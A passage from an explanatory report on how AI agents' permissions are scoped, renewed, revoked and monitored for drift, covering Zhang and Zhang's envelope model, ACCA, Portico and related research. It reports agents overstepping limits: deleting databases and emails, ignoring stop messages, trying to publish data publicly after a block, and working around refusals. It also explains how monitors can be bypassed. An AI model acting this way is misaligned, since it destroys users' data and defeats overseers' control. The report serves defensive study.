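The classification is sometimes arguable. A reasonable person would probably take "find" to mean "show me", so the egg purchase may have been a misreading. At PocketOS, the agent later admitted to violating "every principle I was given", but an agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions look at least partly like mistakes about where the files and data were.

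The best remedy for a permission that is too wide is to narrow the access. A token that could manage domains but not delete databases would have prevented the PocketOS loss, whether the agent misread its task, made a slip or ignored its instructions. But Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the commands it covered go to the reviewer. Narrower access can't stop an agent from making unwanted changes to the files it needs for the task, as with the README.

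When an instruction is ambiguous, the user can state the scope or have the agent ask. The paired prompts support stating the scope, and the low rates in OpenHands suggest that asking works too. For example, the office manager could write "pay only suppliers on this list, and show me any others". She would still have to read the agent's questions, because Yan's participants often approved actions outside the task. A reviewing model helps less here because it has to interpret the same unclear instruction, and in AmPermBench it often gets this wrong.

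When an agent ignores a clear limit, repeating the limit is unlikely to help much. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9% of the paired scenarios even when the scope was stated. In the Replit case, the freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still delete. A "never" rule enforced by software removes that ability. Similarly, auto mode's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or passwords outside the firm, even if the user asks.

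A stop command has the same weakness if it is only another message to the agent. When an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of one of Meta's alignment directors, she repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. OpenAI's comparison of its two models suggests that training may make such behaviour rarer. Monitoring can catch the remaining cases, though sometimes too late to undo them.

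Blocking an action can also lead an agent to overreach in another way. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped the attempt. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

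An agent is often right to look for another way after a refusal, since the refusal may apply only to the method. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach, for example "don't read my passwords file" and "don't do anything that needs my password". If an office manager refuses a payment to a supplier's new bank account, the manager needs a way to tell the agent whether it may pay the same invoice by card.

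## Does a permission survive a change in the agent itself?

Every rate of overreach is specific to a particular model in a particular harness, and both keep changing. Providers replace their models every few months, and agents gain tools, memories and helpers while they work. The office manager's instruction to "pay our routine supplier invoices" may stay the same for years while almost every part of the agent she first tried changes.

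A change can let the agent do more under a permission whose wording stays the same. If a user allowed it to use "the accounting tools" and the software's maker adds a tool for creating payees, the permission now covers that tool too. A change can also alter what the task requires. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent whose test program is replaced by one that also reports to a remote server, so every way of finishing the task now involves sending data out of the company. Replacing a networked check with a local one reduces what the task requires. Sometimes the new requirement is neither larger nor smaller, as when an agent that had to read a stored password must now call an outside service.

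Zhang and Zhang let a permission follow what the task currently requires, but only within a limit that the agent's needs can't move. They set this limit because the harness uses the agent's own plan to work out what the task requires, and an attacker who has planted something in the agent's memory can change that plan.

### An envelope and a ceiling

In their model, a permission fixes three things at the start:

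1. the effect ceiling B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under this permission;
2. the authority that is active at first, P₀, which lies within B; and
3. the transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the permission should survive.

As the work goes on, the harness can propose a new set of active effects. A monitor outside the agent's control then applies one rule:

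active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that only effects in both sets remain. Suppose the manager's ceiling, B, is payments of up to $500 to suppliers on her list. After forty correct payments, the harness proposes letting the agent pay any supplier up to $1,000. The overlap is still payments of up to $500 to listed suppliers. Only a new permission from the manager can replace that ceiling.

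Below the ceiling, the harness can always reduce the agent's authority. Widening that authority, or exchanging one kind for another, requires the kind of evidence the permission specifies, such as a run of correct payments.

If any change since the manager gave her permission is missing from the envelope's list, the monitor suspends the permission before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Suppose her envelope allows new versions of one company's model but not a switch to another company's. A switch suspends the permission even though the agent still wants to pay the same $400 to the same supplier. She may have chosen the first company because of how it handles confidential data, and a payment limit can't protect that choice.

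### From testing to deployment

In the clearest case, nothing about the agent changes. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test on a website's login page. The agent edits files and runs tests on the developer's machine. Once the tests pass, it publishes the fix to the live site. Its model, instructions, memory and tools are the same as before, but a mistake can now lock out customers.

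A system that checks only whether the agent's tools have changed won't detect other changes to the agent. If the session has the developer's publishing credentials, the changed agent can use them.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the developer could set the ceiling to allow editing project files, running local tests and uploading the fix to a separate branch for review. The envelope could cover moving from testing to uploading, but not to deployment. When the tests pass, the harness may add the upload to the agent's active authority because it is within the ceiling. When the agent tries to deploy, the ceiling removes deployment from the proposal, and the envelope suspends the permission.

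The developer might instead plan to release the fix that evening. They could then include deployment in the ceiling but leave it out of the envelope, so that the agent has to check back before deploying. This arrangement makes sense when someone accepts an effect in principle but wants to choose when it happens.

The monitor has to detect when a new phase begins. That is easy if deployment uses its own command, and harder if the phases differ only in purpose. For example, an agent drafting a reply and one negotiating a price may both be writing emails.

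### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six classes. The invoice examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | Invoice example | Why the permission may be stale | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider installs a new model, or the agent learns a new routine | Something different now interprets the instruction and chooses the actions | Test the agent again, and continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
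| Capability | The agent gains a tool for adding payees | It may be able to cause new effects | Work out its authority again, then reduce it or ask for a limited new permission |
| Delegation | The agent starts a helper to read scanned bills | The helper may use authority that the manager never meant it to have | Give the helper less authority, tied to its part of the task |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from preparing payments to releasing them | The next step is more serious or harder to undo | Tie authority to the phase, with a check between phases |
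| Trust context | The agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a lasting rule | An outsider's words can now steer it | Record where the rule came from, and review it before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off the bank's second confirmation | The safeguard that made the permission safe has weakened | Stop until someone with higher authority approves the change |

The classes overlap. Saving a line from an email changes the trust context, and it also changes the control state if the agent treats the line as an instruction. Reading the email once to answer a question may not be a material change.

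The table lists what a firm should check again after a change. Whether the change is material still depends on whether a reasonable principal, or this particular one, would want to decide again. Changes to enforcement are the exception and count as material, because if an agent can weaken its own monitor, the firm can't rely on any other check.

### Why a change can't raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, no change in the agent can lead to a protected effect outside the ceilings that the user has set. They call this non-amplification. The proof distinguishes the effects an action asks for, Req(a), from the effects it actually has when the agent is in state S, Eff(S, a). For every action that the monitor admits,

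Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

where P is the active authority and ⊆ means "is contained in". The first step is an assumption, that an action never does more than the monitor has verified. The second holds because the monitor admits only requests within the active authority, and the third because the monitor has already cut that authority down to its overlap with B. If no protected effect can happen without going through the monitor, the chain covers every effect. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't alter the monitor and that any authority passed to a helper stays within one of the user's ceilings.

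The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. An example in the paper's appendix shows how the first assumption can fail. A permission allows an agent to edit code and run local tests. The harness then reloads its settings and adds a network tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent runs the tests, their output goes to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request for a local test, which is allowed, so it admits it. It would admit every repeat of that request, and each run would send data out. A monitor that applies its rules correctly can therefore still fail if it isn't notified of what has changed.

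Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only individual effects, not their combined result. An agent might read a secret under one permission, then hide it in an apparently unrelated message sent under another. The envelope's list may include both adding a software package and editing a settings file, yet the two changes together may open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open.

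The theorem also applies to the popular idea that agents should earn autonomy through good performance. Suppose a firm raises its agent's payment limit to $1,000 after fifty correct payments and to $5,000 after two hundred, then removes it after a thousand. If the agent can produce all the required evidence by itself, its own conduct can eventually remove the limit, so the firm has no guaranteed limit even on the first day. A track record can help the firm decide how much authority to activate below a ceiling. To guarantee a limit tighter than the ceiling, the firm needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or the manager's signature.

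Authority earned this way also tends to stay, because a record of correct payments doesn't disappear and the harness will keep proposing the widest authority that record has ever justified. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any authority that the agent hasn't used for some number of steps. The agent can earn it back, so this reduces the authority it typically has but doesn't lower the worst case.

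The paper formalises the problem but reports no data on how often changes make permissions stale in deployed systems. Zhang and Zhang propose repeating the same tasks while introducing controlled changes and recording how often old permissions persist, how often an agent then causes effects beyond its original authority, how often harmless changes suspend a permission, and how often users have to authorise again.

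### What a sub-agent inherits

An agent often starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its work. By default, the sub-agent may run in the same environment and have the same logins as its parent. Zhang and Zhang hold that an agent's authority to create a sub-agent doesn't entitle the sub-agent to its parent's full authority. Agency law is similar in that an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent.

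Their rule gives the sub-agent at most the overlap between its parent's authority and what its subtask requires. If the invoice agent can read the mailbox and pay listed suppliers, a helper that reads scanned bills can read the mailbox but can't pay anyone. The same rule applies if the helper starts its own helper, so authority never grows along the chain and every agent in it stays within the manager's ceiling.

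The appendix also lets a permission limit the number of protected actions, and a sub-agent's limit can't exceed its parent's. But the rule doesn't divide that limit among sub-agents. If an agent with a limit of twenty payments started ten helpers and gave each the same limit, the helpers could make two hundred payments in total unless the permission also restricted the number of helpers. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it limits the kinds of effect and the things affected, not how often the effects occur. The payment tool therefore needs to keep one running total for all the agents that draw on the manager's permission.

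### Authority with a version number

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) also has the principal set a ceiling on the agent's authority. But whenever something relevant changes, ACCA recalculates how much authority current evidence justifies, so it has no separate permission that survives or lapses.

If an agent rewrites its own routines and moves from version 17 of its harness to version 18, the test results for version 17 are still accurate, but they describe a system that is no longer running. Even if the agent has become more capable, that alone doesn't justify keeping its old authority. A firm could limit the agent to making recommendations until new test results are in, keep only the permissions that the old evidence still supports, or keep them all if the old tests were designed to cover this kind of change.

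ACCA separates three kinds of change. An irrelevant change, such as a new colour theme on the trading dashboard, does not affect what the agent may do. A relevant change could affect the evidence, policy or approval for a particular action. A change is authority-material only if recalculating the agent's authority gives a different result. For example, a trading agent may have a limit of $10,000 per order and approval for one $8,000 order, conditional on clearance from the compliance department. If compliance withdraws the clearance, the agent must not place that order, but its general authority does not change.

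Each authority-material change, whether it expands or reduces the agent's authority, advances a counter called the authority epoch, and every approved action carries the epoch number from when it was approved. Suppose an order is approved under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that compares the numbers rejects the order, which then needs a complete new approval under epoch 42, while a program that treats everything in the queue as approved would submit it. A system that checked only for edited rules could miss the change, because nobody edited a rule or revoked anything.

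The queue is an illustration. In the test, the researcher presented an order approved under epoch 1 directly to a checkpoint after the epoch had moved to 2, and the checkpoint rejected it before it reached a simulated broker. The test doesn't show what would happen if authority changed after the check but before a real broker executed the order. The epoch also doesn't move when the clearance is withdrawn, so that case would require a second counter, which the prototype lacks.

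In other tests, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority because the old evaluation no longer applied. In an unfamiliar market, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading ended. The original limit and live trading were restored when the familiar market returned. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy allowed live trading with a $5,000 limit. A new dashboard theme did not affect the agent's authority.

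These results show that the program follows its rules in one simulated domain. Someone had to declare beforehand which evidence depended on which conditions, and the prototype can't discover a dependency that nobody declared. Zhang and Zhang's envelope fails more safely here because any kind of change that isn't on its list, including one nobody thought of, suspends the permission, provided that the monitor notices the change.

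### Three triggers for renewed consent

Agents also agree to other people's terms. When an agent uses an online service, it may accept the service's conditions for its principal, and American law on electronic transactions can bind her to them even if she never saw them. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a protocol that requires the agent to consent again in three situations:

- the service publishes new terms;
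- the agent's capabilities change; or
- the agent begins to act for a different person.

The second trigger exists because a new model may interpret the same clause differently. For example, an agent that accepted a ban on "aggregating" customer data might, after a change of model, no longer interpret the ban as covering a weekly sales summary. The agent records a fingerprint, a short code computed from its model's name, its list of tools, and settings such as its standing instructions. If any of these changes, so does the code, and the protocol blocks further use of the service until the agent has gone through every clause again.

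Kadaboina concedes that it is unclear which capability changes are "material". The current design treats every change in the fingerprint as a trigger, even a small edit to the instructions. The design also leaves open whether an agent should have a grace period to finish work in progress. The service can't verify the fingerprint, because the agent reports its own.

The fingerprint also misses some changes. It doesn't include the agent's accumulated memory, and it stays the same when a provider updates a model without changing its name. Moving the agent from testing to deployment wouldn't change it either.

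Renewal takes little effort in this design because software reads the terms. Kadaboina once built a similar system for human customers, whose median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. But renewing a principal's permission is different from an agent renewing its own acceptance of a website's terms. If a new model could confirm that the manager's instruction still covered it, it would be authorising itself.

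### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators of medical devices have a similar problem with software that improves after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is slow for AI software that the manufacturer wants to retrain regularly. Manufacturers can therefore submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

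1. a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each change must meet; and
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August and keeps the three parts. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but under the 2024 text, departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a version covering all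 kinds of medical devices among the documents to finalise.

An FDA change plan is a transition envelope with tests attached. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This guards against drift, because a series of small updates can't gradually shift the standard for comparison. An updated version can serve for comparison only once the FDA has cleared it separately.

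The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, though its duties for them are still being phased in. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes the provider determined and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications.

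Most agents run on general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model poses "systemic risk" and a third of 10²³ when it doesn't.

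That threshold determines who has a provider's legal duties, but it would be a poor test of whether a permission survives. Someone can rewrite an agent's standing instructions or connect it to a bank account without any training. Replacing the entire model can also leave the agent's payments unchanged. The rule on substantial modification is more useful here because it depends on whether anyone planned the change and whether the system still does the job for which it was assessed.

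### Renewing too often and never renewing

Existing systems mostly make one of two errors. The table adapts Zhang and Zhang's comparison.

| Rule | What ends the permission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for a session | No change at all | A changed agent keeps authority that the user gave to the old one |
| Approval of each action | Every action | Constant prompts |
| Fingerprint of the agent's entire state | Any change, however small | Harmless updates stop the work |
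| Fingerprint of the tool list | A change to the tools | New models, memories and task phases go unnoticed |
| Transition envelope | A kind of change that isn't on the list | Someone has to write a good list |

Suppose the office manager's agent gets a new model every month and a tool update every week, and saves something to memory every day. If every change required her consent, she would get 429 requests a year about an agent that pays 240 invoices. She couldn't tell from a message like "Your agent has been updated. Continue?" whether the new model was better or worse at reading invoices. She would soon be approving requests out of fatigue, and the firm's records of her consent would mean very little.

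If she is never asked, mistakes can continue unnoticed. Suppose a new model wrongly pays 5% of invoices, for instance by treating reminders as new bills. At twenty invoices a month, the firm loses about $400 a month until somebody notices.

A test is more informative than a prompt, and software can run it without taking up her time. The new model can process past invoices without making any payments. If it makes errors on 5% of invoices, it still has about a 36% chance of making none in a test of twenty. With sixty invoices, or three months' worth, the chance falls to about 5%. Past invoices are mostly ordinary, so the test should also include invented cases, such as a familiar supplier with new bank details.

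The manager could therefore borrow the FDA's method and approve a plan for future changes once. Under the plan, a new version of the same company's model may take over if it makes no mistakes on the sixty invoices and stops at every invented fraud. Until it passes, the agent can prepare payments but not release them. This restriction needs no new consent because it only reduces the agent's authority. Switching to another company's model or giving the agent a tool for adding payees would end the permission. Something other than the agent must run the test and keep the results, so that the agent doesn't supply the evidence for its own authority.

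The plan depends on knowing when the model has changed, and providers can update a model without telling anyone. The manager can ask for a fixed version or for notice of updates. If the provider offers neither, the firm can run the test every month instead.

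## How are lapsed permissions and gradual drift detected?

A monthly test on old invoices can show that the model has changed, but not that the manager's reason for giving the permission no longer applies, or that the agent has slowly begun to pay a wider range of bills. Few systems deal with either problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire.

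### Giving a permission an end

The simplest defence is to decide in advance when a permission stops.

| What ends it | Invoice example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Pay invoices until 31 March | The manager's reasons may change in February |
| A number of uses | Make twenty payments | The agent could make all twenty in a minute |
| Completion of the task | Pay invoice 1047 once | Something reliable has to report that the task is complete |

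In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that authority should end when the reason for it ends, regardless of the grant's expiry date. They see the date as a practical safeguard that limits how long a stale permission can do harm. They use "ghost execution" for actions that continue under a valid login after the purpose has ended. A payment agent that keeps renewing a software subscription for a closed project would be an example.

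Expiry on completion fits the purpose most closely. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure its benefit in *CreepScope* by counting the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need at each step. In their smallest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, two are unneeded at every step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is 0.

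Granting access later therefore reduces the total, but it doesn't deal with lapsed permissions. Under both of the longer-lasting schemes, the agent can still read the file and change the setting when it sends the message. Across twelve simulated workflows, both schemes left the same average amount of expired-but-usable access. In a small test with the model Qwen2 7B, a planted instruction asked the agent to send a second email after the approved one. The agent sent it in all nine runs where the sending permission persisted and in none of the three where it had expired. This is the best case for expiry by step, because the researchers had told the software exactly which permission each step needed.

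### Granting and withdrawing one file

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a program that determines on its own when a step is over. It sits between a coding agent and its tools and follows a written contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request and what is off limits. In the main example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`.

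1. The agent starts with the API file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. Portico refuses, because the contract never allows them.
3. It requests the serialization file, which the contract makes available on request. Portico issues temporary handles, which are codes that work only for the files in that grant.
4. The agent reads and edits the file using the handles.
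5. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handles. The agent is back to the access it had at the start.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and Portico refuses. The file's name is still in the conversation, but the name alone doesn't open the file.

The fifth step works because Portico ran the tests itself. Portico also accepts a signal from the software that manages the workflow or from an authenticated person, but it ignores a message from the agent that the subtask is complete. In the invoice case, the bank's confirmation of the payment, rather than the agent's own report, could end the agent's access to a supplier's account.

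Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed all ten test runs. Portico then refused all ten attempts to reread the file, while the other version allowed them all. When the agent tried to write to a file after its access should have ended, Portico blocked all six attempts and the other version blocked none. These tests check that the mechanism works but don't estimate how often agents misuse old access.

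Withdrawing access made some work fail. On one set of coding tasks, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. On real software projects, it completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or left no way to regain it, and sometimes the model didn't request it again. The user can at least see an unfinished task, whereas leftover access is easy to miss. Someone also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

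### Withdrawing a permission while work is under way

Portico handled one request at a time. If a permission ends after a payment has passed the check, the payment will still go through unless the tool checks again just before paying. Bucci and colleagues think some race of this kind is unavoidable.

It is harder to confirm that work has stopped when the agent has passed some of it on. Suppose the manager withdraws the permission on Friday, after the agent has scheduled a payment for Monday and sent a batch of invoices to a helper agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of stopping are weak evidence. A reply that confirms cancellation may mean only that a service received the request. The scheduled payment is still at the bank after the agent's program exits. The helper may still have its own login after the agent's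 login is revoked.

Shutting down everything connected to the agent would go too far, because the helper may also work for the finance director under a separate permission. That work should continue, but the helper must not finish the manager's invoices by treating them as the director's.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that works as follows:

1. A central ledger ends the current version of the manager's permission, so nobody can issue new authority under it. It also fixes the list of services involved and of handovers still in transit.
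2. Each service sets up a fence, after which it rejects any action that relies on the old permission.
3. Each service accounts for the relevant actions it accepted before its fence, and every handover must have a recorded outcome.
4. Shared work continues only if another current permission is enough to authorise it, and the system records the switch.
5. A separate checker returns one of three verdicts: the old permission can have no further effect, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. Running out of time never counts as success.

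The checker's favourable verdict means that no listed service will accept a new action under the old permission, and that the records account for every relevant action a service accepted before its fence. It doesn't mean that those actions have been reversed. A payment that the bank accepted after the manager's decision on Friday but before the bank's fence still counts as valid.

The proof assumes that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a fence and that the services keep honest records. If a supplier's website had no fence, the verdict would remain "insufficient evidence". In tests without real providers, all 17 scenarios ended as expected, and the checker rejected all 44 deliberately corrupted records. A late action got through when the system relied on cancellation alone and when it ended the permission centrally without fences. For the office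 manager, the lesson is to cancel scheduled payments at the bank as well as the agent's login.

### The scope-creep ratio

An agent can also drift while its permission is still in force. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a measure for robots that pass tasks to one another:

scope creep = 1 − |C ∩ S₀| / |C|

S₀ is the set of actions the person originally permitted, and C is the set the last robot in the chain now treats as permitted. The paper doesn't test the measure. The same formula, applied to a log of recent actions, gives the share of those actions outside the original scope.

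Suppose the manager originally permitted payments to five named suppliers.

| Month | Payments | To the five suppliers | Scope creep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 22 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 30 | 21 | 0.30 |

Because the ratio uses the original list, it shows the total drift even when each month's change is small. But it counts every action equally, so one $40,000 transfer to a stranger among 99 ordinary payments gives only 0.01. The ratio also depends on how the agent divides its work. If the agent split each of the 21 ordinary payments in month 12 into two, the ratio would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 with no change in who got the money. And if the permission says "routine suppliers" instead of naming five, someone has to decide which payments fall outside it.

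Drift can also be sudden. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the permission. In one task, an agent that already has a contact's details is asked to draft a follow-up email, and it searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The models that completed the most tasks went out of bounds in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without going out of bounds, so the overreach was usually avoidable. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so these figures don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

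Most of this overreach was excessive data collection early in the task. A monitor that waits for a trend over several weeks would detect it too late, so data access needs checks from the first step.

### Comparing the agent with its earlier record

Checking actions one at a time can miss a change in their overall pattern. Fernandez (2026) proves a version of this claim in *From Admission to Invariants* for rules that judge each action separately. Fernandez proposes recording how the agent behaves when it first receives permission, including how often it uses each tool and how far it passes work down a chain of helpers. The software then keeps comparing recent behaviour with this fixed record.

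In one simulation, the agent gradually reduced its use of low-risk tools from 75% of its actions to 15% but never used a forbidden tool. The ordinary rules triggered no alarm. The comparison with the frozen record triggered one 206 steps after the drift began. When the drift consisted of longer chains of helpers, the alarm came after 80 steps. At five steps per invoice, 206 steps is about two months of the office manager's invoices.

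Fernandez also tested a monitor that compared the agent with its own history. The monitor's drift score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 while the drift continued, because the new behaviour had become part of the history. Simple programs chose the tools in all these tests, so it isn't clear how well the method works with a real model. Two other papers also report simulation results. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor flagged all seven agents with artificially added drift and none of ten ordinary ones. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions.

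A frozen record can become outdated. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), researchers changed a setting, which made an agent's choices more random. The score of a failure detector that still used the old record fell slightly, from 0.818 to 0.793, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A new record raised it to 0.814. But updating the record automatically would bring back the problem that Fernandez found, because the record would change along with the agent. The manager should approve each new record and keep the original.

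She also needs to know how much an agent's behavior varies when nothing is wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running the same tasks repeatedly, since a single run gives little information about normal variation.

### A test that can run every day

An ordinary statistical test assumes that someone fixes the number of observations in advance. If the manager repeats it every day and stops at the first alarming result, chance alone will eventually produce one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a test that allows continuous checking. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with $1:

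wealth = Πᵢ exp(λᵢXᵢ − λᵢ²/8), with an alarm when wealth ≥ 1/δ

Xᵢ is how far observation i lies above the normal rate, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing that observation. If nothing has changed, the wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ.

Suppose 5% of the agent's payments went to first-time suppliers when the manager gave permission. With λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds at $20. A payment to a first-time supplier has X = 0.95 and multiplies the wealth by about 1.43. Any other payment has X = −0.05 and multiplies it by about 0.96. If the share of first-time suppliers rises to 15%, the alarm typically takes about 150 payments, or more than seven months at twenty a month. A rule that makes the agent ask about every first-time supplier would catch the change at once. The test is more useful for agents that act thousands of times a day and for patterns that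 are hard to write as a rule.

A long quiet period delays the alarm further. After 200 normal payments, the wealth will typically have fallen to about two cents, and the test then needs roughly 350 payments to detect the same change. An older method, Page's CUSUM, avoids this by resetting the score whenever it falls below its starting point. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) traces the development from CUSUM to newer methods that combine restarts with betting. With restarts, false alarms will eventually occur, but the methods control the average time before one does. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet applied tests that allow continuous checking to the evidence used in governing AI systems.

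### What a sample can prove

A reviewer can also check a random sample of an agent's actions. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and the reviewer checks 300 and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 100 violations a month.

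As a rough rule, if n reviews find no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no violations. With 300 reviews, the upper limit is 1% if none finds a violation and about 1.6% if one does.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. In an earlier experiment on approval prompts, volunteers with a full log missed roughly a third of violations. If the reviewer misses that many, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 300 clean reviews. Someone other than the agent must also choose the sample. Even then, a sample will probably miss a single disastrous payment, so it makes sense to review every large or irreversible action and sample the rest. With only twenty payments a month, the office manager can check them all against the bank statement.

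### False alarms, missing records and privacy

A monitor that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors on census data for thirty simulated days with no real change. With 50 records a day, one widely used detector raised an alarm on all thirty days. With 200 records a day, it raised an alarm on 1.6 days on average. Another detector rarely gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the real changes. The best performer in these tests did well at both avoiding false alarms and catching real changes, though a shift in one column of a table is easier to detect than a change in an agent's conduct.

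When failures are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one in a hundred runs goes wrong, and the detector catches every failure but also flags 10% of good runs. In 1,000 runs it raises 109 alarms, of which 99 are false. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms will probably start to dismiss them, as people do with permission prompts. The harness could respond to an alarm by limiting the agent to preparing payments until someone checks, but frequent false alarms would then stop much of the work.

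Monitoring also depends on what the log contains. A record of a successful $400 payment doesn't include the lost discount. Bucci and colleagues warn that a log may show that an authorised agent acted but not that it passed part of the job to another program. Outside records, such as bank statements and suppliers' accounts, help fill these gaps.

Logging more reduces privacy. Jenkins and colleagues describe a "traceability paradox", in which the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. A full log of the invoice agent's work might copy employees' private messages from the mailbox into a second place where others could read them. The workshop suggested research on layered logs, access that depends on the reader's role, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence, but it didn't test any of these.

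The firm could record the payee, amount, account number, time and permitting rule for each payment, and leave the emails where they are. It could delete the detailed entries after a set period, but it should keep the original list of suppliers and the monthly totals. Without them, nobody could tell next year how far the agent's payments had drifted.
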